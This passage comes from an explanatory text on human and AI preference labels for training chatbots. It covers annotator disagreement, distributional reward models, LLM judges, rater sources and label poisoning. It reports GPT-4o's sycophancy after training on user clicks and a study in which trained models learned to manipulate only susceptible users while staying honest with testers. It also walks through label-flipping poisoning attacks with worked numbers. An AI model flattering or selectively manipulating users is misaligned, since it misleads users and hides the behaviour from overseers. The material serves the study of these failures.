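The order of the gaps stays the same as long as e is below one half. At one half, all shares become 0.5 and the labels contain no information. Above one half, the preferences reverse. Occasional misclicks therefore don't change the order, provided they are equally likely on every pair. If annotators accidentally flip 30% of their labels on long, tedious pairs and none on short ones, a 90% preference on a long pair falls to 66% and looks weaker than a 70% preference on a short pair. Someone who deliberately flips labels on particular items can do much more harm.

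A shared bias can reverse the majority preference rather than just pull it towards an even split. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose the shorter answer on its content, but 30% of all votes go to the longer answer regardless of content. The shorter answer then gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the votes and loses. Collecting a thousand votes instead of five only makes the estimate of that biased 42% more precise. Weighting votes by annotators' estimated accuracy doesn't help either, because annotators with the same bias agree with each other and so look reliable.

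### Reward models barely notice disagreement

In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues traced split votes mostly to taste and unclear requests. They also tested what reward models learn from such votes. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, they trained separate reward models on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every vote, and tested the models on about 500 new pairs from each dataset.

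The table shows how strongly the Bradley-Terry models favoured whichever answer they scored higher. Each figure is an average probability, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

| Votes on the test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
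| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more decisive about contested pairs than about agreed ones. Training on all votes made it less decisive about both, by almost the same amount. On HelpSteer2, models were less decisive about contested pairs, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. A second type of model, which predicts the annotators' scores from 1 to 5, behaved similarly.

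These results are compatible with the calculation for the bakery pair, where training on all votes gave a contested pair a small gap, because that pair was in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people would disagree, and a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by giving the two answers similar scores. It did this fairly well for ties, probably because tied answers are often alike. But a contested pair might contain a long answer and a short one, and a model that has learned to favour length will score them far apart.

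The MultiPref test contains only 127 agreed and 178 diverging pairs, so small differences between those rows mean little. Larger models may be better at predicting which pairs people disagree on, so the experiment's results may not hold for them.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Their mean-variance model outputs an average score and a standard deviation, which represents how much annotators differ about the answer. Subtracting answer B's distribution from answer A's gives a bell curve of score gaps. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and a larger one as a significant preference. Negative gaps indicate preferences for B, with the same cutoffs. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who would choose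 that label.

Suppose the average gap is 0.4 in favour of A, about the same as in the bakery pair:

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation of the gap 0.5 | Standard deviation of the gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 29% |
| A slightly better | 41% | 19% |
| Tie | 54% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 4% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 17% |

An ordinary reward model would treat these two pairs alike, even though people hardly care which answer they get in one, while in the other many care a great deal and disagree. Training compares the model's predicted shares with the actual votes. It also accounts for the tendency of annotators who judge two similar answers to score both high or both low.

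The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the models find contested pairs, meaning those on which annotators had significant preferences on both sides. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ordinary models, a small gap between scores counted as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-variance model, a large predicted spread also counted.

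| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability for each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than chance. The best distributional model improved on the best ordinary one by 0.16 on both datasets, from 0.458 to 0.615 and from 0.489 to 0.648. The mean-variance model achieved this without losing accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. On HelpSteer2, the largest gain came from a slightly less accurate model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5.

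A predictor with an AUROC of about 0.65 is still far from reliable. A developer who used it to remove contested pairs would also discard many pairs on which people agree. A more sensible use would be to choose which pairs get extra votes, which would cost less than collecting extra votes on every pair.

A model that can output a distribution of ratings won't necessarily learn about annotator disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that gives each possible rating its own probability, so it can represent an answer that some people rate very high and others very low. But the model learns from pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the paper's analysis shows that the training objective pushes the chosen answer towards the highest rating and the rejected one towards the lowest. If two of five annotators object but the pair has only a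 majority label, the objective doesn't reflect their disagreement.

### Language models as judges

Developers often evaluate chatbots by asking another language model which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt on the same types of pairs. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner for 64.6% and 57.3% respectively, but the rate was 65.0% for the diverging pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

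The judge also favoured particular ways of handling contested requests. When one answer complied with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually won, and those that plainly said the model could not comply usually lost. For unclear requests from another dataset, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify.

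This can distort comparisons between chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied while others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the complying answer. In another six, a chatbot asked for clarification, and that response lost in five. The sample is small and was selected for divisiveness, but a developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points for following it. The researchers recommend evaluating general ability only on prompts where people agree.

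The suggestion that a judge should declare a tie whenever people disagree is less convincing. If four out of five users want the shorter answer, a chatbot that provides it is doing something right. A benchmark that reported divisive prompts separately would keep this information without treating one side's taste as a measure of ability.

### Acceptable answers that pooling discards

Asking annotators to choose one answer also hides cases where they would have accepted several. For example, annotators asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Someone from Sabah or Sarawak may have good reason to give the later date. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that picking a single winner can remove answers that are valid from another point of view.

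Researchers had three language models each answer 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged the answers to each prompt, marking every answer as acceptable or not and giving a short justification. They could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

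Choosing single winners also made the answers look less evenly matched than they were:

| Answer position | Prompts on which it won | Prompts on which most participants accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, so it can't show that they shared a considered view. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If every rating had been random with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

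The written justifications are more persuasive. In a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations, because it gave them realistic options. Chua and colleagues measured what a winner-only label would discard, but they didn't train a reward model, so they didn't measure how this would affect a chatbot. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the acceptances could still give two popular answers nearly equal scores.

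### The case for one pooled reward

A chatbot still has to send the bakery user one reply. Chua and colleagues accept that a single reward is useful for optimisation. Zhang and colleagues note that even developers who care about different views often choose one consistent policy for contested requests, such as refusing if any user would want a refusal.

Always following the majority's preference can also satisfy more people than copying the split. Suppose 60% of users want encouragement, 40% want frankness, and the chatbot can't tell which kind a user is. Encouraging everyone would satisfy 60% of users. A chatbot that encouraged a random 60% and was frank with the rest would satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

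A chatbot may become one-sided even if its reward model learned from every vote. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, full optimisation multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B started out equally likely and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes A about 60 times as likely as B.

A single reward is easiest to defend if the majority's choice does little harm to everyone else, but vote counts don't measure that harm. Three people who would merely find a blunt reply unpleasant outvote two who would lose their savings after an encouraging one. If the developer knows that the request divides people, the chatbot could first ask the user whether she wants encouragement or a frank assessment, although a judge like the one on WildBench might mark it down for asking.

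## Who makes the choices: paid raters, experts, users and language models

The encouraging answer about the bakery won by one vote, so replacing one of the five annotators could reverse the label. Developers get their labels from paid raters, subject experts, users of the product and language models. These sources differ in their knowledge and in what leads them to favour an answer.

| Source | What it knows | What pays or moves it | Typical error | Who can get in |
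|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The labelling policy and everyday life, but rarely the user's situation | An hourly wage or a fee per task, and the wish to keep the job | Hurrying, misreading a rule, choosing at random when nothing seems better | Anyone a labelling firm or crowdwork platform accepts |
| Expert | The subject, often from the viewpoint of one school of thought | Higher pay and professional standards | Applying a personal framework consistently, with few colleagues to notice | People with the right credentials |
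| User | Her own situation and what she wanted | Pleasure or annoyance at an answer | Approving of what feels good now, or of a false claim she can't check | Anyone with an account, including people who vote in bad faith |
| Language model | A great deal of written knowledge, but only as much about the user as the text contains | Its training and the prompt | Repeating one mistake on every similar item | Whoever chooses the model or writes its prompt |

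The groups overlap. A psychiatrist who rates answers for a fee is both an expert and a paid rater, and a rater who secretly asks a chatbot which answer to pick submits a language model's label as their own.

### Raters who give their own opinion

OpenAI chose the contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, so the researchers' opinions influenced the labels much as an unwritten policy would. Anthropic let the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF follow their own intuitions, so the labels depended on who happened to take the job. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each, with one annotator per prompt.

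The Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, mostly at Meta, paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Under the dataset's descriptive policy, annotators saw four answers at a time and chose the one they preferred. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and the researchers supplied others so that many people would judge answers to the same prompts. At least ten annotators did so for each of 2,582 prompts. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

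The researchers' main finding is that recruiting varied people isn't enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. For example, if someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious reply still has to pick one, and the developer can't learn from her choice what she wanted.

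Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens using two contrasts from a worldwide survey of values. The first is between traditional, religious values and secular, rational ones, and the second is between survival values, such as economic and physical security, and self-expression. When a model generated four answers to an everyday prompt by the usual method of independent random sampling, on average 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. When the researchers instead asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

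This also changed what models could learn. The researchers tried to train models to favour each of the four kinds of values, using preference pairs built from different sets of answers. When the answers were sampled independently, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their originals only about as often as chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, they did so around 70 to 90% of the time. A judge based on GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows which sets of answers can convey a preference, but not whether people would like the trained models.

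A separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries is harder to interpret. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to represent opposing values, and each participant got an average score from 0 to 1 for each pair of values. The scores varied widely within every country. Almost all of the English answers from 21 language models were on the secular and self-expressive side, compared with only 41% of the participants' scores.

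Some of this variation may be chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which would concern the two contrasts, or seven each if evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer seven times would have an expected score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so scores of 0.35 and 0.65 would be common. The 41% therefore can't be read as the share of people whose settled values the models match. The evidence that the models' answers lack variety is much stronger and doesn't depend on these scores.

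### How the mix of raters changes a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ratings from different groups of annotators produce different models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be objectionable.

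The groups rated the same answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages compare raters, not models. They come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

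The researchers trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers. The table gives the difference pooled over all seven models.

| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference in the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
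| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but only 3 to 5 percentage points in size. Each was limited to the quality being rated. Women's toxicity ratings, for example, had no significant effect on a model's emotional awareness.

The experiment shows that the mix of annotators changes a model, but it does not show that liberal or White annotators give better feedback. Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. Their more generous ratings may have made it harder to distinguish good answers from bad ones in training. Or the standard used by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may be closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Ali and colleagues report that the judge agreed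 with human experts 85% of the time, but those experts also had to decide what counts as emotionally aware, so which model is better depends on whose standard is applied.

Two members of the same group, such as two women or two conservatives, also often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group. A developer who balances panels by gender and politics will therefore still get different labels from different panels.

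The way the researchers combined ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the models before training, while training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between female and male feedback. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by 0.039, but raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers, so this version had far less training data. The amount of data probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, as majority voting does, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229.

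### When expertise is worth paying for

Labelling firms have moved towards more qualified annotators. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), the labelling company Scale AI began with many contractors doing simple work and gradually recruited better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. OpenAI began relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts.

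Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* that whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. They used 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators identified the topics a reviewer gave an opinion on, such as food or service, and labelled each opinion positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words for the thing being reviewed. For "The pizza was great", the full label would be "pizza", food, positive.

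Donhauser and colleagues used each of four sets of labels, from crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert, to train or prompt several models. They tested the models on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. Crowdworkers earned £9 an hour, and students received course credit. Three annotators from the same group labelled each sentence, and the majority decided the label. The language model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled every sentence five times, again with a majority vote. The expert was one doctoral student, who checked and corrected labels from an earlier project.

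On the easier task, the choice of annotators hardly mattered. For any given model, the best and worst sets of labels were at most 1.5 points apart on F1. The harder task separated them much more clearly:

| Model tested on the harder task | Crowdworkers | Students | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, a small fine-tuned model | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| MvP, a small fine-tuned model | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
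| Gemma 3 27B with 50 examples in the prompt | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

Every model did worst with the crowdworkers' labels. Many crowdworkers had marked overly long passages or split one phrase into several labels. All the models did best with the expert's labels except Gemma, which did best with labels it had produced itself.

Part of the expert's lead may come from familiarity with the project's conventions. The expert, a doctoral student, had helped curate the earlier dataset and worked from updated guidelines, whereas most crowdworkers and students had little or no experience of annotation. The study also had only one expert, so it can't show how much another would have disagreed. A developer can train people to follow one convention on a question such as where a phrase begins. But the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues'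 study disagreed about what a good answer was, despite their expertise.

Two of the students made a mistake that looks like a difference of opinion. They thought they had to label every topic, so they marked service as "neutral" in sentences that mentioned only the food. Agreement in the two affected batches was about 51% and 52%, compared with 82 to 85% in the others. Donhauser and colleagues kept these labels because such misunderstandings are common. They later added a warning for the crowdworkers to clarify the policy, which took almost no effort.

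Gemma's five runs agreed with each other about 90% of the time on the harder task, compared with 72% for the two people who labelled the test sentences. But the five runs came from one model, so their high agreement mostly shows that the model gives consistent answers. The researchers estimate that running a model like Gemma on one's own hardware costs at most $0.0025 per sentence, compared with £0.41 for three crowdworkers. A leading commercial model would have cost about $0.36 per sentence.

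### Users and the thumbs-up button

Users know things that crowdworkers and experts cannot, such as whether the advice answered their question, and their feedback is free and plentiful. But the user who asked about the bakery can click thumbs-up as soon as she reads the encouraging answer, months before she finds out whether the bakery makes money.

OpenAI had a well-known failure with this kind of feedback in 2025. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within days it withdrew the update because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a passage that a user copied to the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

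A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It also included other changes, such as to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI also wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

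A simple sum shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward model gives the frank answer about the bakery 1.6 and the encouraging one 1.0, while a model trained on clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The developer adds the two scores, with a weight w on the clicks:

total = primary score + w × click score

| Weight on clicks | Frank answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
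| 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The primary reward model hasn't changed and still scores frankness higher, but training favours encouragement once w exceeds 1.5. The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out the other changes in the update.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and that the company went ahead because of good results with users. Those results came from A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with those of other users. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly with the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to increase, so a model that had learned to flatter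 was likely to pass.

It isn't clear how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI blamed overtraining on them, but OpenAI's second post lists them as one of several changes that may have contributed. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these changes without retraining the model with one change left out at a time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right if a thumbs-down is a better measure of an answer's quality than a thumbs-up.

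Paid raters can correct for some of this. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for 404 Media, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors read the conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and criticise several answers. Some also see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT about before. This gives them a little of the user's knowledge without her wish to hear good news, but she loses some privacy. OpenAI filters out personal details but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

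### Training on simulated users

A model can also learn to flatter or deceive only the people who are susceptible to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

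Susceptible users may influence training even when they are only 2% of all users. Suppose 60% of all users give an honest answer a thumbs-up, while a manipulative answer gets one from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the rest.

| What the model does | Average share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 60% |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6% |

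Manipulating every user earns much less approval than honesty, but manipulating only the susceptible ones earns slightly more. Training therefore rewards selective manipulation, as long as the model can tell from the conversation who is susceptible. The developer sees approval rise from 60% to 60.6% and has no reason to suspect manipulation. A tester who neither is susceptible nor pretends to be would receive only honest answers.

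The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers. Both remedies helped in some settings, but in others the trained models became manipulative in subtler ways.

The experiments show that a small number of users who reward manipulation can be enough for a model to learn it. They don't measure how many real users would reward it, or how strongly, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because it was so widespread, but flattery aimed at one user in fifty would be much harder to notice.

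### Language models in place of people

Many developers openly use language models as annotators. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers according to written principles. As Buyl and colleagues point out, it applies only one principle at a time, drawn at random, and uses each one many times during training. For the user who wants to invent work experience for a résumé, the model may prefer the answer that offers to help if it draws "be helpful", but the other answer if it draws "prioritise the common good". When principles conflict, the label for a single pair can therefore depend on chance, and the balance over many pairs depends on which principles are on the list. Anyone who can edit that list can change many labels at once, which would take much longer with human raters.

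A developer who pays for human labels can also end up with a language model's. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early attempt to measure this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They then ran the 46 summaries through a classifier they had trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of such texts.

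The classifier rated 21 summaries (46% of the total) as more likely than not to come from a language model, including 15 (33% of the total) with at least 98% confidence. These counts produced the often-quoted range of 33 to 46%. With so few summaries, the uncertainty range is 20 to 45% for the lower figure and 31 to 61% for the higher one. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the study did not measure how often annotators let a chatbot choose between two answers.

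Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had observed answers from language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, the share was 60%. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem at some point and don't measure the proportion of answers that came from a model. Some of the other 56 researchers may have had careful workers, and some may not have checked for model-written answers.

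Of the 44 respondents who found such answers, 41 had expected them, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often by warning workers or adding attention checks. The other ten had taken none, and half of them said they didn't know what to do. After finding the answers, 57% of the 44 excluded at least some of them, while 14% left some in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 survey respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

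Velutharambath and colleagues point out that whether AI use does harm depends on the purpose. It may matter little when someone only needs facts looked up, but it matters a lot when the labels are supposed to represent people's opinions. Suppose three of the bakery annotators decide for themselves and prefer the frank answer by 2 to 1. The other two take their answers from the same chatbot, which recommends encouragement both times. The recorded vote is 3 to 2 for encouragement, although most of the annotators who decided for themselves wanted frankness.

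This problem also affects research that compares human labels with those of language models. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help, but they admit that some of their students and crowdworkers may have used a language model anyway.

### Contractors removed for using AI

The companies that train chatbots have the same problem with their own contractors. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors, and spoke to three people who did work for OpenAI. All three said the rules forbid reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI. Two said people had lost their work for using it, and one called this the quickest way to be thrown off a project. A contractor who admitted to using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems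 with the "authenticity" of the work.

Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that its contracts prohibit contractors from using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Neither Mercor nor the contractors gave figures for how often this happens, so the report shows that the practice exists and that the firms take it seriously, but not how many of OpenAI's labels it affects.

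Higher pay evidently hasn't stopped annotators from using chatbots to do their work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments for Project Lily. An annotator who earns that much has more to lose if the firm removes her, but if she is paid by the hour and expected to work fast, a chatbot still makes the job easier. The contractor who lost work told Cox they found no joy in it and needed "a little boost".

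Cox also quotes a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and whom the article doesn't link to OpenAI. This person claimed to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random without paying attention to them, or by picking the worst one on purpose. The claim is anonymous and unverified, and the contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference among hundreds of other raters. If the claim is true, the deliberately bad choices would do more harm than the random ones, since each of them cancels out an honest vote.

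## How labels can be used to steer a model

The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The effect depends on what that person can change and how everyone else votes. Label poisoning means deliberately supplying false or slanted labels to change what a model learns. The simplest kind is a label flip, which replaces one annotator's label with its opposite. Random mistakes flip labels in both directions, whereas an attacker can choose which labels to flip and always flip them the same way.

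### What an attacker can change

A paid rater usually controls only her own labels. When comparing two answers to a prompt, she can pick the wrong one. Someone who supplies the answers can influence a model without changing any labels, because honest annotators then label those answers.

| What the attacker can change | Who could do it | Which labels are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own labels | A dishonest rater or expert, or someone who controls a language model that labels | Labels from paid raters, experts and language models |
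| The answers being compared | Someone who contributes answers or images for others to judge | Labels from any source, even if every annotator is honest |
| The prompts | A user of the chatbot, or a contributor who writes prompts for a dataset | User feedback, and datasets that take prompts from outsiders |
| Public votes | Anyone who can use the voting site | Votes from open comparison sites |

These powers can overlap. A chatbot user chooses the subject of her feedback by writing the prompt, then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer the chatbot writes. Some paid annotators also write prompts, as they did for the Community Alignment dataset.

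### Contested items are cheap to turn

Suppose a share p of the votes on a pair favours answer A, and an attacker changes a share f of all votes from A to B. The share for A falls to p − f, so the vote is tied when:

f = p − 0.5

An attacker who can't change existing votes has to add new ones for B, and needs twice as many.

| Share of 100 votes for A | Votes to flip for a tie | Votes to add for a tie |
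|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 |

Random flips at a rate of 10% would lower a share of 0.55 only to 0.54, because most of them cancel out.

With five annotators, one switched vote turns the 3 to 2 majority for the encouraging bakery answer into a 3 to 2 majority against it. Reversing the 5 to 0 vote for Canberra takes three switched votes, so a dishonest annotator would need two accomplices. Training on every vote rather than only the majority doesn't protect the bakery pair either. One switched vote moves the best-fitting gap between its two scores from 0.41 to −0.41, while one switched vote on the Canberra pair still leaves Canberra ahead by 1.39.

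A rule that removes outlying votes can even help the attacker. Nvidia's rule keeps the three closest scores and rounds their average, so the bakery votes of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2 gave the label −2, "A is better". If the annotator who gave −1 gives +1 instead, the rule discards the two remaining votes for A as outliers. The average of +1, +1 and +2 then rounds to +1, "B is slightly better".

Contested pairs are less useful to an attacker who wants to teach a model something plainly false. Changing their labels can determine whether a chatbot encourages people or warns them, but it won't teach the chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A single pair has little effect among thousands, so the attacker has to change many labels to favour the same behaviour before the model learns a pattern.

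### How many flips does it take?

RankPoison, an attack from 2024, flipped preference labels so that language models learned to write longer answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how many flips such an attack needs. Their attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers.

Their proof starts with a reward model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. Let a pair's label be 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 if she chose the second. For each feature, the labels affect training only through one sum over all pairs:

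sum = label_1 × difference_1 + label_2 × difference_2 + …

Each difference is the first answer's value for that feature minus the second answer's. Two sets of labels that give the same sums therefore train the same reward model, even if one set contains many more flipped labels.

For example, a model might have a single feature, length, and be trained on three pairs in which annotators always chose the longer answer. Suppose the longer answer is 1 unit longer in the first two pairs and 2 units longer in the third. The length differences then sum to 4 across the pairs where the longer answer is labelled as preferred. Flipping the first two labels lowers this sum to 2, and so does flipping only the third. The best weight on length is 0 in both cases, so flipping one label can have the same effect as flipping two.

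Kusaka and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the fewest label flips needed to produce a given reward model. On artificial data, the lower bound and their practical estimate of the upper bound differed by a factor of about 3 to 4. The researchers could reduce the number of flips once the pairs outnumbered the features by roughly five to one. A reward model with more features is harder to attack this way because the attacker has to match more sums.

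The proof assumes that the attacker knows the features and can set the probability of each label to any value, not just flip whole labels. It also assumes that the developer finds the exact best weights. If training also changes the features, as it often does, the researchers can give only a worst-case limit, which they call conservative.

They therefore tested the idea on language models trained with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the whole model. They started with a version of RankPoison that flipped 5% of the labels, then used their method to find a smaller set of flips.

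| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

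The attack designed to flip fewer labels reduced the number of flips more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. It made no reduction on a third dataset, with 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs.

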